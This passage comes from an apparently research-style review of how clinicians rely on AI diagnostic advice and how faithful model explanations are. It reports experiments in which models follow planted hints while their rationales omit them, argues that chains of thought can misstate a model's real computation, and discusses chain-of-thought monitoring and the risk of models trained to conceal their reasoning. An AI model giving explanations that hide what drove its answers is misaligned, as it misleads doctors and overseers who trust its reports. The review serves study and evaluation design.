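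At the start, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with a written explanation, but the difference between the two could be due to chance (the 95% interval for adding the explanation runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 better). When the model was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any format. With explanations, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better (correlation 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the model).

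Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient to the model's errors, but the physicians were usually wrong on these cases before any advice, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, so the 38 or so who received written explanations saw about 95 in total. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have been right on only about 11 of those before any advice. If the model's advice had led them to abandon a few of those correct answers, the change would have been hard to distinguish from chance. Switching from one wrong diagnosis to the model's wrong diagnosis would not have affected the score at all.

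The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The share who were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the model was right, was 6.7 points higher among students than among physicians (0.4 to 13.0). This supports the idea that expertise helps, but the measure has a similar weakness, because it also counts students who didn't follow the model but would have misdiagnosed the two or three relevant images anyway.

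The timing of the advice may also matter. The share of physicians who were deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the model's prediction and written explanation before diagnosing the image themselves, the largest increase for any format. Across all formats, however, physicians' final accuracy was only about two points lower when they saw the model's advice first, with an interval from nine points lower to five points higher.

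### Deliberately wrong advice

Some researchers have planted errors in a model's advice because waiting for it to make mistakes produces few to study. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They worked through six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. Half received the original advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

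Doctors with the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with correct advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). They also put the right diagnosis first less often, by an adjusted 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). These averages include three cases without errors, so the differences on the flawed cases were probably about twice as large. No group worked without advice, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. It also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the diagnoses.

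Long experience doesn't stop doctors from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Unlike the physicians in the skin study, these radiologists were usually right to begin with, so their deference showed up as a drop in accuracy. The system gave only a category on the standard rating scale, so doctors may follow bad advice even without a persuasive rationale.

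Showing doctors that a model relies on something irrelevant may not be enough to protect them from its errors. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned clinicians in 13 US states to see a model's predictions with or without explanations. Deliberately biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reduce the harm. Yet the explanations highlighted what the biased models were using, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

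This finding gives less reason to hope that a faithful explanation will expose a bad decision, as it would in the imaginary epilepsy case. These clinicians had comparable information about the model and still did worse. However, a highlighted region is easier to misread than a sentence, and more of them might have noticed the problem if they had been told in writing that the model had relied on bone density.

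### Explanations that seemed well supported

The third statement concerns how *convincing* an explanation is, and most of these experiments didn't ask doctors to judge that before deciding. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked for a similar judgment in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In the system they built, the general model Llama-4 Scout answered dermatology questions and cited passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians first answered 16 questions each alone. They then saw the system's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer.

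The system helped overall, raising physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The risk appeared in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92.0%) when they found no citation supportive, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they found at least one supportive. Physicians who had been wrong also switched to the system's right answer more often when a citation seemed supportive (76.9%) than when none did (34.0%).

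The gap in resistance is too large to dismiss as chance, but it doesn't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomize how supportive the passages were. A physician who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. The passages were also source texts, not the model's account of its reasoning.

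Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, randomized the order in which 85 doctors and medical students used different kinds of explanation. The participants knew how to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each saw 80 cases: 20 with advice alone, 20 with advice and a heat map, 20 with advice and text, and 20 with all three. The advice was right 70% of the time. Text alone led to significant over-reliance, and adding the heat map reduced it.

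Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Participants were more likely to agree with a wrong diagnosis when its explanation was clinically accurate. In one example, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly. In another, the model wrongly diagnosed partial lung collapse, but its poorly rated explanation helped participants notice the mistake.

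This study comes closest to addressing specialization, because its model learned to write explanations from real radiology reports. It would have picked up radiologists' vocabulary and their ways of expressing certainty. But Kayser and colleagues didn't compare the model with a general one, so the over-reliance could come from written explanations of any kind.

### Reliance on an answer and its real causes

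Doctors do act on wrong advice, but the evidence is mixed on whether a more convincing rationale makes them do so more often. The X-ray study found that text increased reliance, while the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong diagnoses no more often with a detailed argument than without one. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review covering many kinds of explanation, found that they improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

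None of these experiments measured whether a language model's rationale was faithful. Spitzer and colleagues checked GPT-4's explanations for correctness, but didn't change the cases to see what its diagnoses depended on. In the skin study, GPT-4V, a general model that reads images, explained predictions made by a separate image model. It could describe visible features that fitted a prediction, but it wasn't reporting its own decision. When the image model mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. If a layperson believes that explanation, it shows that the explanation is persuasive, but not whether asymmetry influenced the image model.

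The results also don't show whether specialized models are more or less likely to mislead doctors, because none of these studies compared a specialized language model with the general model it was built from. To test this, researchers could ask doctors to commit to a diagnosis, then show them the same right or wrong answer with a rationale from one of the two models, chosen at random. They could compare how often each model's rationales led doctors to abandon a right diagnosis or correct a wrong one, and use perturbation tests to measure how faithful each model's rationales were.

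## What expert reviewers can and cannot learn from an explanation

The doctors in these experiments used a model's advice to decide whether a diagnosis was right. Experts who oversee a model also need to detect when it relies on something it should ignore, and to predict how it will answer in other cases. A rationale can help them check a diagnosis and still be useless or misleading for the other two tasks.

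One exam question in the study by Afolabi and colleagues describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, whose white blood cells contain large pockets of microbes. The right answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. Suppose a model gives that answer only because a note in the prompt named the syndrome, then justifies it by citing the hair and the blood cells. A pediatrician can check these findings against the record and medical knowledge, and will correctly accept the answer. But the pediatrician can't tell from the rationale that the model copied the diagnosis from the note, and will expect it to correctly diagnose the next child with silver hair, when it may just repeat whatever diagnosis the next note contains.

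To check the answer, the pediatrician has to know how the rationale relates to the patient and to medicine. The other two tasks depend on how the rationale relates to the model, which medical knowledge cannot establish. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar case, in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar training examples but explains it with textbook medicine. They accept that the explanation could help a doctor verify the diagnosis, but warn that it could also hide systematic errors.

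### Hints that the explanations left out

Afolabi and colleagues planted hints that worked like this note. They tried both wrong hints and hints that named the correct option, and searched each explanation for phrases that acknowledged the hint.

| Model | Followed a wrong hint | Mentioned a wrong hint | Mentioned a correct hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% | 0% |
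| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 0% | 0% |

Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether it mentioned the hint (41 of 51 cases) or not (39 of 49). When it did mention the hint, a reader had the chance to discount the answer.

Reviewers can learn much less from an explanation that doesn't mention a hint. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patient records contain a misleading note, and the models treat these notes as they treated the hints. Claude would follow the note in 80 records, or 8% of the total. Among the 949 answers that don't mention a note, Claude would have followed one in 39 cases (4.1%), about half the overall rate. With ChatGPT, the rate would be 7.4% both overall and among answers that don't mention a note.

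When the hint was correct, all three models answered at least 99% of questions correctly. They would have got most of these right without the hint, so explanations that omitted it were usually faithful. But the correct hint changed the models' answers to 9–14% of the questions, and none of the explanations mentioned the hint. These unfaithful explanations are the hardest for an expert to detect, because the answer is right and the argument for it is probably reasonable.

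Some of the omissions may be less serious than they look. The models had only two to four sentences to give their reasoning, and the search for set phrases would have missed subtle acknowledgements. Afolabi and colleagues also point out that following a line that states the correct answer is unsurprising in a model trained to follow instructions.

Another of their experiments shows why an expert can't treat every omission as suspicious. The models saw three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, then answered a question whose right answer was a different option. They chose B in only 1–2% of cases, and their explanations never mentioned its position. Those omissions were faithful, because the position had almost no influence. But an expert reading only the explanation can't distinguish them from the omission of a hint that did influence the answer.

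### Redacting the quoted evidence

In the same study, Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models to support each step of their reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. They then redacted one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for 10% of the quotations from ChatGPT, 11% from Gemini and 12% from Claude. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models often wrote their rationales to justify an answer they had already reached.

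This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness. For the boy with silver hair, the redaction removed "recurrent bacterial infections" but left a later sentence about his hospital stays for bacterial infections, so even a careful doctor would have kept the same diagnosis. As in the earlier deletion test, a reason can contribute to a diagnosis even if removing it alone doesn't change the diagnosis.

The paper also concludes that removing evidence improved answers more often than it harmed them, but its own figures contradict this. Redaction made 5% of ChatGPT's right answers wrong and 31% of its wrong answers right. But ChatGPT had answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 incorrectly. If $a$ is the original accuracy, $d$ the share of right answers that became wrong and $r$ the share of wrong answers that became right, the change in accuracy is

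$$(1-a)\,r - a\,d = 0.08 \times 0.31 - 0.92 \times 0.05 \approx -0.02.$$

Removing the quoted evidence therefore lowered accuracy by about two points. The same calculation gives a fall of five to six points for Gemini and seven to eight for Claude. (The paper gives Claude's fall as one point in the text and eight in a table, so the table is probably right.) On balance, the models did better with the evidence they quoted than without it, which is slightly more encouraging than the paper's conclusion.

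### Why the physicians did not rate faithfulness

Five physicians then rated the models' answers to 30 posts from r/AskDocs, an online forum where people ask for medical advice. They didn't know which model had written each answer. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT scored 4.0 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 3.5. ChatGPT also scored lowest for potential harm, and all three scored about 4 for logical consistency.

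Afolabi and colleagues describe these ratings as an expert assessment of faithfulness, but a physician can judge whether advice is accurate, consistent or harmful without knowing how the model produced it. The study tested hints and redactions on a different set of questions, so it can't show whether physicians gave high ratings to answers that failed a perturbation test. The prompt also asked for a concise answer, which may have left little explanation to rate.

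One item on the physicians' form was somewhat relevant to faithfulness. They flagged silent error corrections, in which a text contains a mistake but later continues as if it didn't. If a chain of thought calculates the wrong dose but ends with the right one, the written calculation can't be the whole source of the answer. An attentive reader can notice this without access to the model. The physicians flagged it in 0.7% to 3.3% of their ratings, but there are few chances to find it in short answers with few steps.

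### An expert's rejection of legal evidence

Experts may also reject an explanation because it accurately reveals a bad model. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. The classifier is based on LEGAL-BERT, a small language model trained on legal texts, and gives a verdict without reasons. It scored 0.77 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

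The researchers therefore used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the parts of each case that seemed to have led to the verdict. MaRC looks for a small set of passages that preserve the classifier's prediction on their own and whose removal weakens it. ISR scores words in several ways and keeps the selection whose removal changes the prediction most.

To measure faithfulness, they compared the probability $p$ that the classifier gave its original verdict $\hat y$ when it saw the full text $x$, only the extracted passages $R$, or the text without them:

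$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max\left(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid R)\right),$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \max\left(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus R)\right).$$

They then rescaled both scores against a baseline text with every word hidden. Separately, a legal expert read the passages from ten cases without the rest of the text and judged whether they supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to reach one.

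| Source of the passages | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both of the expert's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.45 | not rated |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts, despite strong faithfulness scores. Only MaRC's scores are strong, however, and ISR's sufficiency was barely better than that of a random selection. MaRC also has an advantage on these scores because it chooses passages by optimizing almost the same quantities they measure. When the researchers instead hid the highest-scoring words throughout the dataset and trained a new classifier on what remained, ISR did better than MaRC, but neither was the best method.

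Suppose the classifier relies on dates and stray words that happen to be more common in cases with violations. A faithful selection would consist of those dates and words. A lawyer would be right to find it unconvincing, but the fault would lie with the classifier. Replacing the selection with well-chosen legal passages would please the lawyer but hide what the classifier relies on.

The study can't show how often this happened. Many of the passages were fragments such as "stated that, based", and some stopped just before or after an important legal term. The classifier may have used the whole phrase, in which case the extraction method made a reasonable decision look absurd. An expert's rejection of an explanation is good evidence against a model only if other tests have shown that the explanation is faithful. Researchers could test this by changing the dates in a case to see whether the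 classifier's verdict changes, then show the expert complete sentences instead of fragments. They should also ask more than one expert, since one person made all these judgments.

### Predicting answers to other cases

Experts can test an explanation by using it to predict the model's behaviour, without guessing what happened inside the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines a task in which a person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer a different question. A good explanation should allow such inferences for many new questions, and the inferences should be right.

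*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports a large test of this kind with 18 general models. It used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, including descriptions of patients with possible heart disease and patients with breast cancer. Most pairs came from real datasets and differed in at most two details. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation from the first. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

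$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain would be one third. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests the explanations contained some information about the particular model, and were not just plausible arguments for its answer.

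But about 6–9% of the explanations from larger models led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, whereas someone who accepted the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

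Explanations also helped people predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions about general knowledge in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Hong and Roth told participants to predict the model's answer rather than give their own, which may be harder for experts with firm views about a case. Language models acting as judges improved too, but the stronger judge gained only about half as much as the weaker one, mainly because it already predicted well without explanations. Neither study tested doctors or lawyers.

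An average gain in predicting a model's answers is also weak evidence about rare influences on those answers. For example, an explanation that cites silver hair could help a pediatrician predict the model's answer whenever a child's record has no misleading note, but fail when it has one.

### The dispute over chains of thought

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation of a model without further verification. They require the written steps to affect the answer, the answer to depend on the reasoning, and the chain to include every critical cause. They also require the reasoning to be sound, which is a strange condition for faithfulness because, as they acknowledge, a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

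Their deeper argument is that a chain of thought can describe only part of a model's computation, because the model performs many computations in parallel and a chain of thought is a single sequence of words. They cite a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with other calculations, but its explanation described adding the digits and carrying the one. That explanation was wrong about the model's computation, but a reader can still use it to check that the answer is 95.

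To test whether researchers overlook this problem, GPT-4o was used to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought. It judged that 21.7% relied on chains as accounts of how a model works, including 14 of 35 medical papers and 3 of 13 in law and finance. The overall figure is approximate, because when a person classified 100 papers on the same five-level scale, the ratings were within one level of GPT-4o's only 80% of the time. Even a one-level difference can separate a paper that presents a chain as an explanation from one that relies on it.

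Barez and colleagues first published their argument in July 2025. Zaman and Srivastava replied that December, showing that a hint can influence a model's answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it. When they removed the hint from the question but kept the chain, the hinted answer often still became more likely.

If a wrong hint changes the answer by changing the argument, the argument should contain a mistake that an expert checking it can find. But in many cases the hint also affected the answer directly, and that effect doesn't show up in the argument.

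Asking the model the same question several times only partly helps. It helped reveal hints that came as a professor's suggestion, but in the smaller models it made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or given by marking the answer with black squares. These results also depend on a language model that the researchers used to detect mentions of hints. When Zaman and Srivastava checked its work, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it had found only 31% of the real ones.

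METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, defends chains of thought on practical grounds in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It suggests treating the chain as a scratchpad that helps a model with difficult tasks, and asks whether the chain contains enough information for developers to monitor the model. A model that needs to write out a complicated plan may have trouble hiding it. This argument is weaker for many medical exam questions, which models often answer about as well without a chain. Even when a model doesn't need the chain, though, the chain may still be faithful.

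Another objection is that people also misreport why they made a decision. A doctor may recognize a disease at a glance and then defend the diagnosis with textbook criteria. Barez and colleagues reply that other people can question the doctor and check documents, and that training can teach a model to conceal what it is doing. The comparison is still useful, because colleagues who review the diagnosis check the argument and, over time, the doctor's record, without certifying what went on in the doctor's mind.

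The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. An argument can justify an answer no matter where the argument came from, which is why step-by-step explanations could help the radiologists. But its origin matters when someone uses the argument as evidence about the model.

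### What reviewers should certify

It follows that reviewers should certify only what they can establish from the case, the rationale and their own expertise.

| Statement | Can the reviewer certify it? |
|---|---|
| The facts in the rationale match the record. | Yes, with access to the record |
| Those facts support the answer, and nothing omitted from the rationale outweighs them. | Yes, with the full record and enough time |
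| The answer is right. | Sometimes, but the outcome may not be known yet |
| The model relied on the reasons it gave. | No, this requires perturbation tests or evidence from inside the model |
| The model did not rely on anything improper. | No, this requires tests of specific cues |
| The model will treat similar cases in the same way. | No, this requires its answers to such cases |

The second statement requires the reviewer to read more than the rationale. In the case of the boy with silver hair, a model that followed a wrong hint could argue coherently for another immune disorder by citing the infections and leaving out the hair. A reviewer who checked only the quoted facts would find them all in the record.

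Experts are still essential for finding improper cues, because they know which facts should not affect a decision. A pediatrician could point out that the model should not simply repeat a referring doctor's diagnosis, and testers could then change that diagnosis while keeping the symptoms the same. Reviewers should report any improper reason that a rationale cites, but they should not certify that the model ignored a cue just because the rationale doesn't mention it. The form should also let them answer "cannot verify", so that they don't have to make a claim about the model based only on a convincing argument.

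## How to measure persuasiveness and faithfulness separately

An evaluation needs expert ratings to measure whether a rationale is convincing and perturbation tests of the same rationale to measure whether it is faithful, because neither method can replace the other. Afolabi and colleagues collected ratings and ran perturbation tests, but on different questions. Kang and colleagues had experts rate their legal model's rationales, but when they edited the facts, they tested only the model's answers.

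A complete evaluation would compare a specialized model with its general counterpart, such as MedGemma-27B with Gemma 3 27B. Both models would answer the same cases and explain their answers. Experts who didn't know which model was which would rate the explanations. Perturbation tests would check what influenced the answers. Other experts would then decide whether to accept each answer, including the wrong ones.

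### Fair conditions for both models

A prompt that suits one model better than another can create a difference unrelated to medical training. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medical language models with their general base models. They searched up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples for each model separately and kept the most accurate. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models were significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, with no significant difference in the rest. Medical training looked more useful when they used one fixed prompt for every model and skipped the significance tests.

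Evaluators should choose each model's prompt on practice cases and keep it fixed once the real test begins. Jeong and colleagues measured only accuracy, and their models are now old, but this precaution still makes sense because prompts also changed faithfulness scores in the small before-and-after study by McMillan and colleagues.

The main comparison should use cases where both models gave the same answer, right or wrong, so that differences in accuracy don't drive the ratings. Assigning both models an answer to defend would supply more of these cases, but the rationales would not explain the models' own decisions, just as training rationales written to support a known verdict don't explain how it was reached. Cases where the models agree may be unusually easy, so the evaluators should also report ratings for the other cases, separating right answers from wrong ones.

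### Professional vocabulary and length

Suppose a man has kidney disease, and a urine test in his record shows heavy protein loss. He is short of breath and has swollen legs, and both models wrongly diagnose heart failure. The general model writes, "He is short of breath and his legs are swollen, so his heart is probably pumping poorly." A clinician could rewrite this as "Dyspnea and lower-limb edema suggest impaired cardiac output." The new version sounds more professional but gives the same two findings as reasons for the same wrong answer.

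If experts' average ratings are $r_G$ for the general model's rationales, $r_R$ for the rewritten ones and $r_S$ for the specialized model's, then

$$r_S - r_G = (r_R - r_G) + (r_S - r_R).$$

If the ratings were, for example, 3.0, 3.6 and 3.8, the rewriting would account for 0.6 of the 0.8-point gain. The remaining 0.2 could come from a better choice of facts, a better argument or greater length.

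The clinician who rewrites the explanation must not add reasons. If the new version said that the man's breathing was worse when he lay flat, experts might prefer it for that finding rather than its vocabulary. Someone else should list the reasons in each version and reject any rewrite that changes them. Rewriting can also make a text clearer, so the same clinician should write a second version in ordinary language with equal care. The difference in persuasiveness between the two rewritten versions is then a better estimate of the effect of vocabulary alone.

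Rewrites should stay close to the original length, but specialized models often write more than general ones, and length affects both faithfulness scores and ratings. Siegel and colleagues point out that an explanation repeating the whole question would pass any test that only checks whether it mentions an influential word. Correlation scores avoid this problem, but they still depend on how much a model writes.

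Siegel and colleagues therefore propose asking each model for both concise and comprehensive explanations. They compare the share of influential insertions that an explanation mentions with the share of uninfluential ones. Suppose one model's short rationale mentions 40% of the influential insertions and 20% of the uninfluential ones, while another model's long rationale mentions 80% and 60%. The long rationale mentions twice as many influential insertions but is no better at distinguishing them from uninfluential ones. If each model wrote at only one length, both would score 0.6 on Siegel and colleagues' measure, where 0.5 means that the explanation gives no information about which insertions mattered.

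### Testing the rationales that experts rated

A model may give different reasons when asked the same question twice, so evaluators need to save the exact explanation that the experts read. They can then compare the reasons in it with how changing each fact in the case affects the model's answer. If the model wrote the explanation before answering, they can also edit it and have the model continue from the edited version to see whether the answer changes.

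In the heart failure case, the record might include a referral note that says "suspected heart failure". If changing the note to "suspected pneumonia" changes the model's answer, the note helped drive that answer. The general model's rationale and its professional rewrite both omit the note, so they get the same score on this test. Editing the professional rewrite would not fairly test the general model's reasoning, because the model didn't write that text.

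The tests need checking too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test that compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. The method that paper adapts also included positive controls, where the right result is known. For faithfulness, evaluators could plant a hint that changes the answer, then write one rationale that includes the hint's influence and another that omits it. A test that can't distinguish the two won't detect subtler omissions.

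### Whether experts accept wrong answers

Experts who have just rated a rationale have studied it more closely than they would at work, so a separate group should make the decisions. Each expert in this second group would diagnose the case before and after seeing the model's answer with one version of the rationale, chosen at random. The main outcome is the share of wrong answers they accept. The share of right answers they accept also matters, because a rationale that made experts reject every answer would stop them from accepting wrong ones but would be useless.

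This part of the evaluation needs many wrong answers. If experts accept 30% of them with the general model's rationales and 45% with the specialized model's, a study needs about 160 independent judgments per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A model that is right 80% of the time makes only about 67 errors in 336 cases. Several experts can judge the same error, but their judgments will be partly alike, so each adds less information than an independent one. Adding difficult cases would produce more errors, but experts who see a model fail half the time will probably trust it less than they would in a clinic.

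### Two differences and no average

The evaluation should report the change in persuasiveness, $P$, and the change in faithfulness, $F$, as separate results:

$$\Delta P = P_{\text{specialized}} - P_{\text{general}}, \qquad \Delta F = F_{\text{specialized}} - F_{\text{general}}.$$

These invented scores show what can happen if someone averages them:

| Invented score | General model | Specialized model | Change |
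|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.625 | +0.075 |

The average improves because experts find the specialized model's explanations more convincing, even though those explanations are less faithful. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, since with these numbers the combined score would still rise unless faithfulness counted for at least two-thirds of it. A hospital that saw only the combined score would choose the model whose explanations are more likely to mislead its doctors.

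### How many questions

McMillan and colleagues' 90% intervals for faithfulness extended about 0.29 either side of the score, using 20 questions. Matton and colleagues, whose measure they used, define a model's overall score as the average of its scores on individual questions. The width of the interval should therefore shrink roughly with the square root of the number of questions, $n$. If the two models' estimates are independent, the interval for their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the interval for one model. To estimate the difference to within 0.10,

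$$0.29 \times \sqrt{\frac{20}{n}} \times \sqrt{2} = 0.10,$$

$$n = 20 \times 2 \times \left(\frac{0.29}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 336.$$

Each model would therefore need to answer about 330 to 340 questions, roughly 17 times as many as in the original experiment. This is a rough estimate for planning because it relies on how much scores varied across only 20 questions. Matton and colleagues' interval for one model on 30 medical questions ran from 0.18 to 0.77, and the same calculation with that interval gives about 520 questions.

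Asking both models the same questions reduces the number. Some cases may be easy for any model to explain faithfully, perhaps because one symptom settles the diagnosis. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes this shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for such comparisons. If both models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$ across questions, then

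$$n_{\text{paired}} = (1-\rho)\, n_{\text{independent}}.$$

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number to 168, and a correlation of 0.2 reduces it only to about 269. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for a correlation of 0.5, but the reduction calculated from its numbers is one half.) Nobody knows the correlation for faithfulness scores on a matched pair, so the evaluators would have to estimate it in a pilot study.

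Sampling more answers to the same 20 questions would not help much. McMillan and colleagues had already sampled every version of each question 25 times, and Miller shows that resampling reduces only the randomness in a model's answers, not the variation between questions. Edited versions of one case don't count as separate questions, because their results tend to be correlated. In one of Miller's examples, a reading test with several questions about each passage, ignoring the grouping gave a standard error about a third of the correct size.

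Even 336 questions may be too few to support the claim that specialization does *not* make rationales more faithful. The evaluators would need to rule out any increase large enough to matter, and they should set that threshold in advance, as *A Calibrated Instrument* recommends for such comparisons. If the threshold is 0.10, the upper end of the interval must fall below 0.10. If specialization had no effect, an interval of plus or minus 0.10 would meet this condition only half the time. An interval of plus or minus 0.05 would meet it about 95% of the time but would require four times as many questions, or about 670 with a correlation of 0.5.

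### Why one faithfulness measure is not enough

A large sample doesn't help if the test measures only one aspect of faithfulness. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do well on one measure and then tested them on others. If all the measures captured the same property, improving on one should have improved the rest.

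The researchers used three general models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two question sets, one on elementary science and one on logic. Each model wrote 40 chains of thought per question. The researchers scored the chains on one measure, then trained the model either to imitate the best ones or to prefer the best to the worst.

Four of the measures used Lanham and colleagues' edits to the chain: cuts, dots, mistakes and rewording. Another removed the knowledge behind one step from the model's parameters and checked whether the answer changed. The last compared the words in the question that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the chain, and the researchers used it only for testing. These are the numbers of comparisons in which the score on the other measure rose:

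| Measure used in training | Measure used in testing | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the chain | A different edit to the chain | 45 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| Removing knowledge | Editing the chain or comparing words | 24 of 30 | 23 of 25 |

Training on chain edits also raised the knowledge-removal score in 40 of 48 comparisons across both sets. Gains carried over less reliably between different edits to the chain, which is surprising because these measures look the most similar. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, about half would rise.

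The clearest failure was that training on inserted mistakes lowered the rewording score in 8 of 12 comparisons, including all six on science questions. This is probably because changing the answer raises the score on the mistake test but lowers it on the rewording test. A model trained to react to inserted mistakes could also start reacting to harmless edits.

Training one version of Llama-3.1-8B on inserted mistakes nearly doubled its score on the inserted-mistake test, from 0.097 to 0.191. Its score stayed at about 0.12 when the researchers cut the chain of thought short, and its score on the rewording test got worse. Someone who ran only the mistake test could report that faithfulness had nearly doubled.

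The counts don't show how large the changes were, and some were too small to matter. None of the questions came from medicine or law. Training a model for medicine also doesn't optimize for any faithfulness measure, so its effects might be more uniform. But the results from Sun and colleagues are a good reason not to call a model more faithful based on one test.

An evaluation of a matched pair should at least edit both the case and the reasoning chain, to cover explanatory and causal faithfulness, and report each score separately. The knowledge-removal test took about 20 minutes per question on one processor, compared with 0.04 seconds for cutting the chain short, so adding it for two models and 336 questions would take more than nine days.

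### What existing guidance would miss

Three recent guides cover parts of this evaluation. A useful test of them is Agarwal and colleagues' imaginary epilepsy model, which bases its predictions on the weekday of the appointment but cites blood results in its rationale.

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) provides 14 items for evaluating explanations from medical AI. Clinicians rate relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales. Brankovic and colleagues rightly say that the total of these ratings gives little more than a general impression of usability. They also ask for comparisons with ground truth, consistency checks and a discussion of whether explanations capture causal relationships.

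None of these items would require testing whether changing the weekday changes the epilepsy prediction. The blood results could earn good ratings for relevance and coherence. Brankovic and colleagues warn that explanations produced after the fact don't reliably reveal a model's inner workings. Yet the checklist also recommends using explanations to look for bias, which works only if they are faithful. An explanation that omits the weekday would make this model look unbiased.

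*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for medical imaging that scores explanations on consistency, plausibility, fidelity (its term for faithfulness) and usefulness. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration wrote it, and it represents their own views, not the agency's policy. They say evaluators should assess plausibility and fidelity independently, because an explanation can faithfully show that a flawed classifier relies on patient information in the background of a scan.

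However, Lago and colleagues check plausibility before fidelity, and want explanations to pass both before experts assess their usefulness. A rationale that cited the weekday could therefore fail before anyone found that it was faithful, even though it would be the best evidence that the model was unsafe. The framework also measures plausibility mainly by overlap with expert annotations rather than by whether an explanation persuades a doctor. Its usefulness test involves medical professionals but measures whether they perform better or faster, and they could be faster because they accept wrong answers more readily. The framework centres on heat maps, so evaluators would have to adapt its fidelity tests to written rationales.

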